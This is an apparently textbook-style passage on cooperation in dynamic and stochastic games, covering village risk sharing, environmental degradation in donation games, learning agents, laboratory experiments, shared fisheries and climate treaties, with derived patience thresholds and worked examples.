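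The limited-commitment model fitted consumption much better than either extreme. Allowing transfers to depend on history improved the fit further, though only slightly in Aurepalle. When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to changes in consumption shares, it predicted responses of about 0.125 to 0.13 in all three villages, which is close to the actual responses in Shirapur and Kanzara but less than half the actual response in Aurepalle. The same estimates predicted far more inequality in consumption than the villages had.

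The data do not show how patient the villagers were, because the estimates depend on what the model is fitted to. When fitted to changes in shares, it gives annual discount factors of 0.85 in Aurepalle, 0.95 in Shirapur and 0.94 in Kanzara, with almost no penalty for breaking an agreement beyond the loss of future insurance. When fitted to levels of consumption, it gives 0.70, 0.71 and 0.95, together with penalties, such as social disgrace, equivalent to losing 12% to 21% of consumption every year. Strong penalties can replace patience, so a village that shares risk well may have either patient villagers or strong penalties.

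The model also assumes that households cannot save, although recorded income in Aurepalle was between 1.6 and 2.9 times consumption. Ligon and colleagues scaled incomes down to remove the difference. Saving could weaken cooperation, because a household with savings has less to fear from losing its neighbours' help. It could also strengthen cooperation if the household left some of its assets with its neighbours as a guarantee that it would keep its word.

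Villagers may also insure each other in groups much smaller than the village. In *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited*, the model with village-sized groups predicts that consumption responds more strongly to gains in income than to losses, because lucky households are usually the ones that threaten to leave. The data do not show this asymmetry. In the model, the asymmetry disappears when groups are small, and the model also predicts small groups when households can choose whom to share with.

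## A dilemma in which defection degrades the environment

A farmer's harvest and the demand a cartel faces change regardless of what the players do. In many other situations the state is endogenous, meaning that the players' behaviour changes it. Herders who overgraze a pasture, for example, have less grass the next year. A player who cheats in such a situation can lose twice, because the others may stop cooperating and the environment may get worse. The threat of a worse environment sometimes makes cooperation easier to sustain, but in the simplest case it makes no difference.

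In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a donation game with two states. In each period, each of two players decides whether to give the other a benefit at a cost c to themselves. The benefit is b_A in the rich state, A, and b_B in the poor state, B. The cost is the same in both states and smaller than either benefit. Whatever the current state, the next period is rich if both players give and poor otherwise. The players' total payoff is therefore highest when both always give. In the examples below, c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1.2, so mutual giving earns each player 2 in the rich state and 0.2 in the poor one.

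### Two ways to cooperate

One possible plan is to give in the rich state and withhold in the poor one. A player who follows it, starting in the rich state, earns (b_A − c)/(1 − δ). A player who withholds receives b_A once without paying. The next period is then poor, neither player gives, and the state stays poor for ever with payoffs of zero. Following the plan is at least as good if

(b_A − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b_A, so that δ* = c/b_A.

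The poor state adds no further condition. A player who gave there would pay c, receive nothing and leave the state poor.

The other plan is to give in both states. Let V_A and V_B be the values of a period that starts rich and one that starts poor. Under this plan the following period is rich in either case, so the two values differ only by the current benefit, and V_A − V_B = b_A − b_B. A player who withholds saves c today and makes tomorrow poor instead of rich. This does not pay if c ≤ δ(b_A − b_B), so that

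δ* = c/(b_A − b_B).

The condition is the same in both states, because the partner gives in both and the saving is always c.

With the example's numbers, giving only in the rich state requires δ ≥ 0.33, and giving in both states requires δ ≥ 0.56. If b_B were 2.2, the gap between the benefits would be smaller than the cost, and no δ below 1 would sustain giving in both states. Giving only in the rich state would still require δ ≥ 0.33, because that condition does not depend on b_B.

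Both plans are Markov strategies. Such strategies cannot sustain giving when the state is exogenous, but they can here because today's actions determine tomorrow's state. The state is rich exactly when both players gave in the previous period, so they can rely on the current state instead of remembering what happened.

The plans differ most after a mistake. If the players give in both states, a mistake leads to one poor period, in which both give and restore the rich state, but if they give only in the rich state, a mistake ends cooperation for good. Suppose that each player has a 1% chance of failing to give whenever the plan calls for it. Players who give only in the rich state cooperate for about 50 periods on average and then never again. Players who give in both states spend about 2% of periods in the poor state and earn about 97% of the first best in the long run. They need more patience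 because a player who withholds loses 1.8 once, whereas under the other plan that player would lose 2 in every later period.

### When degradation makes cooperation easier

Suppose the state were always rich and the players used grim trigger. The temptation is c and the loss per period is b_A − c, so the threshold is again c/b_A. Degradation therefore does not lower the threshold. After a deviation neither player gives again, and payoffs without giving are zero in both states, so smaller benefits do not make the punishment any worse.

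Degradation lowers the threshold only if it reduces the players' payoffs after a defection. If the poor state also harmed each player by d per period, as polluted water would, the loss per period would be b_A − c + d and the threshold would be c/(b_A + d). With d = 1, the threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

Degradation also matters if the players resume cooperation while the environment is still damaged. Consider a strategy known as win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player gives if both players did the same thing in the previous period and withholds otherwise. After one player deviates, both withhold once and then start giving again. In an unchanging rich state the deviator gains c and loses b_A − c one period later, so the threshold is c/(b_A − c), or 0.5. With degradation, giving resumes in the poor state, which costs the deviator a further b_A − b_B two periods after the deviation. The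 condition becomes

c ≤ δ(b_A − c) + δ²(b_A − b_B),

and the threshold drops to 0.37.

| Strategy | δ* if the state is always rich | δ* with degradation | Poor periods after one lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, or giving only in the rich state | 0.33 | 0.33 | All later periods |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.50 | 0.37 | Two |
| Giving in both states | None below 1 | 0.56 | One |

Players who can remember the last period's actions therefore need only a little more patience to repair the environment than to cooperate without ever repairing it. The state alone is not enough for this strategy, because it does not show whether one player withheld or both did.

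Memory also helps players who start in the poor state. Players who give only in the rich state never reach it, but grim-trigger players who begin by giving reach it after one period. A discount factor of δ = 0.33 is enough to sustain this, because a player who withheld at the start would lose the same stream of future payoffs.

### When one player can slow the damage

In this game, one player cannot restore the rich state alone, so giving to a partner who never gives is pointless. Mutual withholding is therefore an equilibrium at every δ, as it was in the donation game with a varying cost. This changes when a single player can make a difference to the environment.

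Barfuss (2024) describes such a game in the lecture notes *Dynamic Interactions*. Two players each decide whether to contribute c to a common pot, which is multiplied by r and split equally. In each period, the environment collapses with probability q if neither contributes and q/2 if only one does. Both players receive a payoff of m in every period from the collapse until the environment recovers, which happens with probability p per period regardless of what they do.

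Take c = 1, r = 1.2, m = −1, q = 0.2 and p = 0.01. A player whose partner contributes gains 0.24 on average by withholding for one period. Withholding also adds a 10% risk of collapse, and each period in the degraded state costs 1.2 compared with mutual cooperation. The condition is

0.24 ≤ 0.12δ/(1 − 0.99δ),

which gives a threshold of about 0.67. At δ above about 0.91, Barfuss's conditions imply that a player should contribute even if the partner never does, since a lone contributor still halves the risk of a disaster that lasts 100 periods on average. Mutual withholding is then no longer an equilibrium. In the games of the earlier sections greater patience only added equilibria, whereas here it also removes the worst one.

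Fast recovery makes cooperation harder to sustain, because players have little reason to protect an environment that recovers quickly. If the chance of recovery is 10% per period instead of 1%, the threshold rises to 0.71, and at 50% no δ below 1 is enough.

The patience required also depends on group size. Geng and colleagues extend their two-state game to groups of k players who contribute to a common pot. Each player who withholds adds 1/k to the probability that a rich state turns poor, and a poor state recovers only if everybody contributes. Suppose contributions grow by a factor of 2.8 in the rich state and 1.2 in the poor one, and players contribute in both states. Groups of three then need δ ≥ 0.375. The poor state sets this threshold, because a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit contributed there. Groups of four need δ ≥ 0.75, and the rich state sets the threshold, because each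 player has less influence on whether it survives. For groups of five, no δ below 1 is enough.

### Which strategies spread by imitation

Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues introduced the two-state donation game in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2018). They simulated a population of 100 players who copy successful strategies instead of calculating their best reply. Each player's strategy depends on the current state and on what both players did in the previous round, and players make a mistake about once in a thousand decisions. Everyone plays a very long game against everyone else. Then a randomly chosen player compares payoffs with another and may adopt the other's strategy, with a probability that rises with the difference in payoffs. Occasionally, a player tries a random strategy. Future payoffs are not discounted, which corresponds to δ approaching 1.

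With degradation, populations moved quickly towards full cooperation at benefit levels where neither the rich game nor the poor game, repeated on its own, produced much of it. The authors' numerical analysis suggests that this happens once win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable. In an unchanging game it is stable if b ≥ 2c. In the two-state game it is stable if

2b_A − b_B ≥ 2c,

which is the condition derived above with δ set to 1. With a cost of 1 and benefits of 1.8 and 1.2, for instance, neither unchanging game meets the requirement, but the left-hand side of the two-state condition is 2.4. Giving in both states regardless of the past would fail here at any δ, because the gap between the benefits is only 0.6.

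Evolutionary success is a stricter test than equilibrium in this setting. An equilibrium requires only that nobody gains by deviating, but to spread, a strategy has to earn more than the strategies around it, even when players make mistakes. For players as patient as these, grim trigger is an equilibrium of both unchanging games, since c/b is below 1. It can still do badly when players make mistakes, because two grim-trigger players stop cooperating after the first mistake and then earn almost nothing from each other.

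Hilbe and colleagues also varied how the state responds to behaviour. They tried all eight rules under which the number of players who gave determines the next state with certainty. Players spent more time in the rich state under six of the rules, but they cooperated under only two. Both rules make the next round rich after both players give and poor after both withhold. The state that follows when only one player gives did not matter, because players using win-stay, lose-shift both withhold after a mismatch and then earn zero in either state.

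If mutual giving restores the rich state only with some probability, cooperation is highest when that probability is intermediate. In a version with four players and five states, cooperation was highest when any defection immediately led to the worst state. It was lower when the decline was delayed, and lowest when the benefits stayed high in all five states.

### What learning agents settle on

Geng and colleagues study two agents that learn only from their own experience, rather than by imitating other players, using a standard method called Q-learning. For each state and action, an agent stores an estimate of the discounted payoff that will follow. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random. After each batch of interactions, it adjusts its estimates towards what it received.

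They prove that a profile is stable under this kind of learning if each prescribed action has a strictly higher value than any alternative when both agents follow the profile. This is the one-shot deviation condition again, so the learning thresholds approach c/b_A and c/(b_A − b_B) as exploration becomes very rare.

If the agents in the example explore more, choosing at random 10% of the time, giving in both states requires δ above 0.62 instead of 0.56. Giving only in the rich state requires δ between 0.38 and 0.96, so an agent can be too patient for this profile.

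The upper limit arises because exploration can repair the environment by accident. Suppose ε is 0.01. An agent in the poor state has a partner who intends to withhold but gives by chance in one period out of 200. If the agent gives in that same period, the state becomes rich and both cooperate. The agent's estimates assume that its own later choices will be the best ones, so they predict that cooperation will last until the partner slips, which takes another 200 periods on average. For an agent that hardly discounts the future, giving in the poor state therefore lowers its payoff by 1 but brings an expected gain of about 1/200 × 200 × 2 = 2. The agent starts to give in the poor state, and the profile breaks down. Rarer exploration does not prevent this, because the accidents that restore cooperation and the accidents that end it become rarer together. It only moves the limit, which is about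 0.995 at ε = 0.01, closer to 1.

Grim trigger in an unchanging donation game fails in the same way when the benefit is large enough, exploration is rare and agents are very patient. Giving in both states has no such upper limit on patience. In simulations with benefits of 5 and 2, a cost of 1, δ = 0.999 and exploration that fell to 1%, agents consistently learned to give in both states even when they started out withholding.

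How they left mutual withholding is less obvious, because it is itself stable under rare exploration. Geng and colleagues attribute the escape to chance. Each update used only 64 interactions, and random variation in such small samples can push the estimates from one stable profile to another.

A threshold therefore does not show whether learners will find cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a different learning method, in which agents gradually adjust their probability of cooperating. In the rich state, the benefit is 5 and the cost 1. Any defection leads to a state where nobody earns anything, and the environment recovers from it with a probability of 5% per period. Without exploration, mutual cooperation in the rich state is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/(5 − 0.05),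 or about 0.20. At δ = 0.9, far above this threshold, agents that explored only a little reached cooperation from about half of all starting points and otherwise ended up defecting. With moderate exploration, they reached it from every starting point at which both actions had some chance of being played. An agent that sometimes cooperates by chance helps to keep the environment rich, which gives its partner a reason to protect it. Too much exploration undermined cooperation because it prevented the agents from cooperating reliably.

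### Do people respond to the transition rule?

Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, tested whether people consider how their actions affect the state. In Santa Barbara, 252 students each played 15 repeated games, with changing partners and a continuation probability of 0.75. Each round was a prisoner's dilemma with either low or high payoffs.

Vespa and Wilson's 2018 working paper of the same title lists the payoffs in cents. In the low state, each player earned 100 if both cooperated and 60 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 125 and the partner 30. In the high state, each player earned 180 if both cooperated and 150 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 250 and the partner 75 in the easy version, compared with 300 and 25 in the difficult version.

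The state followed one of three rules. It stayed fixed for the whole game, or it started low and a fair coin flip set it in every later round, or it started low and then depended on the players' actions. Under the last rule, only mutual cooperation raised the state from low to high, and only mutual defection lowered it again.

The thresholds for cooperating in both states under grim trigger follow from the payoffs. In the easy version a player in the high state gains 70 by defecting and loses 30 in every later high round. With a fixed state, the threshold is therefore 70/(70 + 30) = 0.7. With a random state, the average loss is 35 and the threshold is 0.67. With a responsive state, the lone defection leaves the state high for one more round, in which both defect and earn 150, and from then on both earn 60 instead of 180. The condition is

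70 ≤ 30δ + 120δ²/(1 − δ),

which holds from δ = 0.49. The difficult version raises the gain from defecting to 120.

| How the state changes | δ*, easy | δ*, difficult | Cooperation, easy | Cooperation, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (threshold for the high state) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 60% | 35% |
| Random | 0.67 | 0.77 | 56% | 38% |
| Responds to the players | 0.49 | 0.59 | 63% | 61% |

The cooperation rates are from the last five games, when the students had experience. Cooperation fell sharply in the two cases where the threshold rose above 0.75 and hardly changed where it stayed below. In the easy version, where all three thresholds are below 0.75, the differences in cooperation between the rules were small and not statistically significant, although the responsive rule made cooperation far more profitable relative to defection.

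This fits the theory well, but the difficult version also made it worse to be exploited, which discourages cooperation without changing the threshold. In the high state of the difficult version, where no equilibrium allows cooperation, the students still cooperated in 21% of decisions with a fixed state and 26% with a random one. *Cooperation in stochastic games* (Kloosterman, 2019) reports something similar from a prisoner's dilemma with a random element, in which the prospects for future cooperation depend on beliefs about the future. Experienced subjects cooperated more when those beliefs favoured cooperation, but they also kept cooperating after equilibrium no longer permitted it.

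The students relied on memory. They needed to because a lone defection does not lower the high state, so someone who cooperated regardless of the past could be exploited in every round. Under the responsive rule, 96% to 97% of students who had cooperated so far did so again if their partner had just cooperated, but only 17% to 24% did if their partner had just defected. Across all treatments, the best equilibrium strategy with memory matched 81% of choices, compared with 62% for the best strategy that depended only on the state. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people respond to an endogenous state, but it does not test whether they can cooperate by watching the state alone.

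People were also worse than the theory allows at cooperating only in the state where cooperation is sustainable. When the state was random, the students could have sustained cooperation in low rounds alone, which requires δ ≥ 0.56. Of the pairs that cooperated in the first round and were in the low state in the fifth, 79% were still cooperating in the easy version but only 43% in the difficult one. Vespa and Wilson suggest that defections in the high state led pairs to defect in later low rounds too.

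Something similar happened between separate games. When the state was fixed, low-state games had the same payoffs in both versions, but experienced students cooperated in 64% of low-state decisions in the easy version and 46% in the difficult one. This gap was absent in their first game and grew as they played more high-state games, where cooperation was hard to sustain. Each standard deviation of extra exposure to such games lowered first-round cooperation in the low state by about 10 percentage points.

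## Fishers who share a renewable stock

A fish stock shrinks and recovers gradually, unlike the environment in the two-state donation game, which a single lapse turned from rich to poor. Every possible stock size is therefore a state, and a plan for sharing the fish is an equilibrium only if nobody gains by overfishing at any stock size. Long (2010), in *Dynamic Games in the Economics of Natural Resources*, reports that in 2007 fleets were fishing 80% of stocks at or beyond their maximum sustainable yield.

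*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same waters. The model has infinitely many states, but the same patience threshold applies in all of them because the incentive condition does not depend on the size of the stock. This result relies on special assumptions about what a catch is worth and how fish breed.

### What the fishers leave in the water

*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) describes the game for any number n of fishers, each of which is a country. Each year, the fishers see the stock s and choose their catches simultaneously. A catch of c gives utility ln c. If the fishers leave R in the water, next year's stock is R^α, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The stock is measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. With α = 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 grows to 0.5 the next year. With α = 1, nothing grows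 back, so the game describes a resource such as oil.

Suppose everyone always takes a fixed share of the stock. If the stock is 1% larger today, each catch is about 1% larger this year, α% larger next year, α²% larger the year after, and so on. One extra unit of ln s is therefore worth 1 + αδ + (αδ)² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − a), where a = αδ. The shares do not appear in this sum, so every value function has the form

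V(s) = ln s/(1 − a) + B.

Only the constant B depends on how the fishers behave. If each fisher takes a share x of the stock, and a share k stays in the water, then B = [ln x + a ln k/(1 − a)]/(1 − δ).

A sole owner weighs the utility of today's catch, ln c, against the value of the remaining stock R, which is a ln R/(1 − a) plus a constant. The owner does best to catch a share 1 − a of the stock and leave the rest. If n fishers maximise their joint payoff, their total catch is the same and each takes (1 − a)/n of the stock.

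Without cooperation, each fisher treats the others' catches as given and divides whatever they leave in the same way. If each takes a share ω, then ω = (1 − a)(1 − (n − 1)ω), and so

ω = (1 − a)/(n − (n − 1)a).

When n fishers do not cooperate, the share of the stock left in the water falls from a to a/(n − (n − 1)a). With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the efficient plan leaves 45% of the stock. Without cooperation, two fishers leave 29%, five leave 14% and ten leave 8%.

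Two fishers who don't cooperate take larger shares of a smaller stock than under the efficient plan. In this example, the stock settles at 0.29 instead of 0.45, and each fisher's yearly catch is 17% smaller. Amir and Nannerup (2000) show in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* that the long-run stock is always lower without cooperation, and the published version adds that the long-run catch is lower too.

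The fishers overfish because they adjust their catches to the stock. A fisher who leaves a fish in the water knows that the others will take part of the extra stock next year. Amir and Nannerup compare this with fishers who commit at the start to a fixed list of yearly catches. One fisher's restraint then does not increase the others' catches, and the non-cooperative outcome is efficient. They suggest that regulators could ask fishers to announce such lists and penalise departures from them. The proposal works only if the stock is predictable and fishers affect each other only through the stock. According to Long, committed plans are no longer efficient if a larger stock also makes fish easier to catch.

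### Why one threshold holds at every stock

Lewis and Cowen (1982), in *The Great Fish War*, used the theory of repeated games to ask whether a credible threat of retaliation could enforce restraint. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out which agreements fishers can sustain by threatening to return to the non-cooperative catch. The profile considered here is the efficient plan backed by that threat. Everyone takes (1 − a)/n of the stock until somebody deviates, after which everyone takes ω.

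If the others keep to the plan, they leave a share (1 + (n − 1)a)/n of the stock for the deviator to divide. The deviator's best catch is 1 + (n − 1)a times the efficient one. This brings an immediate gain of ln(1 + (n − 1)a), but it also lowers next year's stock, which costs the deviator something even if nobody retaliates. After subtracting this cost and multiplying by 1 − a, the net gain from deviating is

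ln(1 + (n − 1)a) − a ln n.

The loss from each later year of non-cooperation, also multiplied by 1 − a, follows from the difference between the two values of B:

ln(n − (n − 1)a) − (1 − a) ln n.

The current stock contributes the same term, ln s/(1 − a), to the value of keeping to the plan and to the value of deviating. It cancels, and at every stock the condition is

ln(1 + (n − 1)a) − a ln n ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × [ln(n − (n − 1)a) − (1 − a) ln n].

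For two fishers this becomes

ln(1 + a) − a ln 2 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × [ln(2 − a) − (1 − a) ln 2].

If α = 1, then a = δ. The two sides are equal at δ = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5. If α = 0.5, then at δ = 0.5 the left side is 0.050 and the right side is 0.040, and at δ = 0.6 they are 0.054 and 0.068. They are equal at about δ = 0.55, so that is the threshold.

Both editions of Amir and Nannerup's paper misprint the closed form of this condition, giving ln(1 − αδ) instead of ln(1 + αδ). With the wrong sign, the condition would hold at every δ, which would mean that fishers who remember past play could always avoid overfishing.

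The discount factor δ sets the weight on the punishment, δ/(1 − δ), as in every earlier game. Here a higher δ also raises a, the share of fish left in the water under the efficient plan, because more patient fishers want to leave more. The plan therefore becomes stricter. With α = 0.5, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases this share from 25% to 30%. The gain from deviating grows by 9%, but the yearly loss grows by 14% and its weight by half. More patience always helps on balance, because if we divide both sides of the condition by a, the left side falls and the right side grows as δ rises, so they cross only once.

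| Number of fishers | δ* if α = 1 | δ* if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Without limit | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Adding fishers has little effect on how patient they must be to sustain cooperation. In the price-setting cartel, the threshold was 1 − 1/N, which approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. Here it approaches 1/(1 + α) as the number of fishers grows, and with α = 1 it does not depend on their number. Each fisher in a larger group is more tempted to overfish, but the group also depletes the stock much further if cooperation fails, and very small catches give extremely low logarithmic utility.

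The stock's survival may also depend on cooperation. Suppose that whatever the fishers leave grows by 15% a year, without limit, and that δ = 0.9. The efficient plan leaves 90% of the stock each year, so the stock grows by 3.5% a year. If two fishers don't cooperate, they leave 82%, and the stock shrinks by about 6% a year towards zero. Constant growth adds the same amount to every value function, so the threshold remains 0.5 and these fishers are patient enough to cooperate and avoid the collapse.

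### Below the threshold

Fishers who cannot sustain the efficient catch can still agree on a better outcome than they would get without cooperation. For example, two fishers with α = 0.5 need a δ of at least 0.55 to sustain the efficient catch, in which each takes 40% of the stock and 20% is left. Without cooperation, fishers with δ = 0.4 take 44.4% each and leave 11.1%. With the same threat as before, the lowest fixed share they can sustain is about 41.6% each, which leaves 16.7%.

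This partial restraint gives them 89% of the gain from full cooperation. Their welfare loss relative to the first best is equivalent to a permanent 0.5% cut in every catch, compared with 4.1% if they do not cooperate at all. They can sustain some restraint at any positive δ, for the same reason as in the cartel that chose quantities.

Returning to the non-cooperative catch is a fairly mild punishment, because two fishers still leave 11% of the stock. They could instead threaten that, in the year after any deviation, each will take 47.5% of the stock, leaving only 5%, before both return to the efficient plan. If either fails to carry out the punishment, it starts again. This threat works at δ = 0.4. With the stock term left out and everything multiplied by 1 − a, keeping to the efficient plan is worth −1.758 and deviating −1.770, while carrying out the punishment is worth −1.898 and refusing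 −1.904.

If the fishers adjust the severity of the bad year to their discount factor, they can sustain the efficient catch down to a δ of about 0.34. The threshold of 0.55 therefore depends on the particular threat, and overstates how patient two fishers must be. The harsher plan also lets them cooperate again after one very bad year, whereas permanent reversion leaves both worse off for ever.

Cave also studied agreements that hold even when the fishers can renegotiate, because fishers who face permanent punishment have good reason to agree to drop it. In the RAND Corporation version of the paper, he concludes that threats can make all players better off, but that repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation remains possible.

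### When the stock does not cancel

The cancellation requires a given percentage change in the catch or the stock to have the same effect at every stock level. With logarithmic utility, a 10% larger catch adds the same utility whether the stock is large or nearly gone. With the power law for growth, leaving 10% more fish raises next year's stock by the same percentage at any level. In Long's terms, the payoff and the law of motion are both linear in the logarithm of the stock. Fishing must also cost nothing, and the size of the catch must not affect the price. The cancellation still holds with random good and bad breeding years if they multiply the stock, because they then add the same amount to every value function.

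Suppose instead that each tonne of fish is worth the same to a fisher, however large the catch. Two fishers share a stock that returns to 150 tonnes every year as long as they leave at least 100. If they leave less, what remains grows by only 10% by the next year. The efficient plan is to take 25 tonnes each from a healthy stock and to leave a depleted one alone until it has recovered. A fisher who deviates takes everything the other does not, which wipes out the stock.

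At 150 tonnes, a deviator gets 125 tonnes at once instead of 25 a year, so cooperation requires 25/(1 − δ) ≥ 125, or δ ≥ 0.8. A stock of 62.5 tonnes needs five years without fishing to reach 100 tonnes and one more to reach 150. The fishers will wait that long only if δ is at least about 0.85. At 39 tonnes, the wait is eleven years and the requirement rises to about 0.87. As the starting stock approaches zero, the requirement approaches 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The game therefore no longer has a single threshold, and the more the fishers have depleted the stock, the more patient they must be.

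With δ = 0.85, for instance, the fishers can sustain the efficient plan from a healthy stock or from 62.5 tonnes, but not from 56.5. At 56.5 tonnes, waiting is worth 53 tonnes to each fisher and taking everything is worth 56.5. Waiting is still efficient, because it is worth 107 tonnes to the two together. But either could take the 56.5 tonnes alone, so an agreement would have to give them 113 tonnes in total, and no plan produces that much. A harsher threat would not help, since a deviator already gets nothing from the following year on.

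In some models, fishers who start just below the critical stock can instead follow an inefficient plan that still lets the stock grow, and switch to the efficient plan when the stock is large enough to sustain it. They cannot do this in the example above, where any fishing during the recovery makes waiting less attractive.

Harsher threats help sustain cooperation in fisheries where a smaller stock makes fish more expensive to catch. *Cooperation in the commons* (Polasky, Tarui and colleagues, 2006) constructs the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium and uses it as the punishment. Since no credible threat is worse, this punishment sustains the first best for the widest possible range of discount rates, growth rates, prices and numbers of fishers. A companion paper by the same four economists, *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, covers fishers who cannot see each other's catches.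 Like the first paper, it uses a harsh punishment followed by forgiveness. According to both papers, people behave similarly in experiments and in case studies of real commons.

Outside the Levhari–Mirman model, it may be unclear what "the non-cooperative catch" is, because a game can have many Markov equilibria, or it may be hard to show that it has any. Long credits Dutta and Sundaram, among others, with examining when one exists. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that a standard fishery has infinitely many if the resource is productive enough. All of them lead to overexploitation, but some keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough fishers, catching as much as possible at all times is also an equilibrium. The threat of reverting to it could be a strong deterrent, whereas the threat of reverting to a near-efficient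 equilibrium would deter hardly anyone. Stating a patience threshold for such a fishery therefore requires specifying which equilibrium follows a deviation.

In *Harvesting the Commons*, Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger find that the non-cooperative harvest can be efficient if harvesting is costly and there are few users. Users can then sustain the efficient outcome at any discount factor, without threatening to punish one another.

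### The commons in the laboratory

Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, tested whether people cooperate when their catches change the game they will play next. Strategies that depend on past behaviour could have supported the efficient outcome, but subjects found it hard to cooperate. Markov strategies, which depend only on the current stock, became less popular as the incentives to cooperate grew. Even when those incentives were large, however, the most common behaviour was consistent with an equilibrium in Markov strategies.

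Vespa and Wilson's *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015) reports a different result in a prisoner's dilemma with two states, where subjects readily took into account both the state and their partner's recent behaviour. One possible reason is that a defection is easy to recognise when each player has only two actions. In a commons with many possible catches, a fisher who takes slightly more than expected may be cheating or may have a different idea of the fair share. Vespa's evidence also points to strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other player will do.

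*The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* studies a commons where, in theory, sufficiently fast regrowth removes the dilemma and users preserve the resource indefinitely, while slower regrowth leads to depletion. In the laboratory, groups needed both fast regrowth and enough members who were willing to follow a costly rule, a trait the experimenters had measured beforehand, to manage the resource well.

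## Countries that share the atmosphere

A country that burns fossil fuels keeps the whole benefit but shares the harm with every other country. The state here is the stock of greenhouse gases in the air, which shrinks so slowly that today's emissions do damage for centuries. No court can hold a country to a climate treaty. Harstad (2024) recounts in *On International Cooperation* that Canada found it costly to comply with the Kyoto Protocol and withdrew in 2011. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner asked which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that each country wants to comply if it expects the others to. They introduced their model in *Self-enforcing climate-change treaties* (2004) and analysed it more fully in *A strategic analysis of global warming* (2009).

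### Emissions with and without a treaty

Each year, country i chooses its emissions e and receives a benefit h(e), which rises with emissions at first, but at a diminishing rate. It also suffers damage cS, where S is the stock of emissions in the atmosphere at the start of the year. A share σ of the stock survives to the next year, and new emissions add to it. Because damage is proportional to the stock, the model leaves out catastrophes and tipping points. Dutta and Radner defend it as an approximation for the next 50 to 100 years.

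A tonne emitted today adds one tonne to next year's stock, σ tonnes to the stock a year later, σ² the year after that, and so on. Its discounted harm to country i is therefore

m = δc(1 + δσ + δ²σ² + …) = δc/(1 − δσ).

Several economic models of the climate assume that 0.83% of the stock disappears each year. At that rate, m is about 25 times the yearly damage per tonne when δ = 0.97 and about 75 times when δ = 0.995.

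Without a treaty, each country emits until the benefit of one more tonne equals the harm to itself, so that h′(e) = m. Dutta and Radner call this business as usual. Efficient emissions satisfy h′(e) = M, where M is the sum of m over all countries. Neither level depends on the current stock, because an extra tonne does the same harm however much is already in the air.

### Why the stock drops out

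Suppose that countries keep to agreed emissions until one breaks the treaty, and then all return permanently to business as usual. The gases already in the air do country i the same harm whether it complies or not, so they don't affect its decision whether to comply. In the Levhari–Mirman game, the fish stock also didn't affect whether players cooperated, though for a different reason.

Let G be what a country gains in a year by emitting at its business-as-usual level, after subtracting the harm its extra emissions do to itself. Let L be the harm it suffers when all the others do the same for a year. A country that breaks the treaty gains G at once. From the next year on it suffers L, but it still saves G, so its net loss is L − G. The condition is G ≤ δ(L − G)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

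G ≤ δL, so that δ* = G/L.

When N identical countries each have a marginal benefit that falls linearly as their emissions rise, the efficient treaty has each country cut its emissions by some amount x, which raises the benefit of its last tonne from m to Nm. A country that undoes this cut gains (N − 1)m on the tonne worth most and zero on the tonne worth least, so its total gain is G = ½(N − 1)mx. The other countries' cuts are worth L = (N − 1)mx to it. The threshold is therefore one half, regardless of the number of countries or how harmful or lasting the gas is. Harstad finds the same threshold in a simple treaty game.

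Less patient countries can agree on smaller cuts. A treaty requiring half the efficient cut can be sustained if δ ≥ 0.25, and it yields 75% of the gain from the efficient treaty. Dutta and Radner prove that some improvement on business as usual is sustainable at every discount factor, for the same reason as in the quantity-setting cartel.

With a logarithmic benefit, efficient emissions are 1/N of business as usual and the threshold becomes

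δ* = [N ln N/(N − 1) − 1]/(N − 1),

which Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni (2018) derive in *Carbon is forever*. It is 0.39 for two countries, 0.28 for four and 0.11 for twenty. In a price-setting cartel, each new member raises the threshold. Here a new member can lower it, because a country that breaks the treaty loses the restraint of everyone else.

### The least willing country

Climate economists typically use annual discount factors between 0.97 and 0.995, so identical countries that could respond to a breach within a year would easily meet these thresholds. Real countries, however, differ in G and L. The efficient treaty needs a discount factor at least as high as the largest G/L, so whether it holds depends on the least willing country.

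Dutta and Radner report a calibration by Sangwon Park that covers 184 countries in eight regions in 1998. The table shows business-as-usual emissions in billions of tonnes of carbon and the cuts from that level at δ = 0.97. The last column gives the deepest cuts that countries can sustain by threatening to return to business as usual.

| Region | Business as usual | Efficient cut | Deepest sustainable cut |
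|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.50 | 9% | 19% |
| Western Europe | 0.86 | 8% | 22% |
| Eastern Europe | 0.74 | 39% | 27% |
| China | 0.85 | 34% | 47% |
| World | 6.18 | 20% | 29% |

Most regions would accept cuts deeper than the efficient ones, but Eastern Europe would not. Large cuts are efficient there because its technology is old, but the region gains little from them. For Russia, the efficient cut is 39% and the largest sustainable cut is 20%. The efficient treaty therefore fails at δ = 0.97, although the world as a whole could cut emissions by more than the efficient global cut of 20%.

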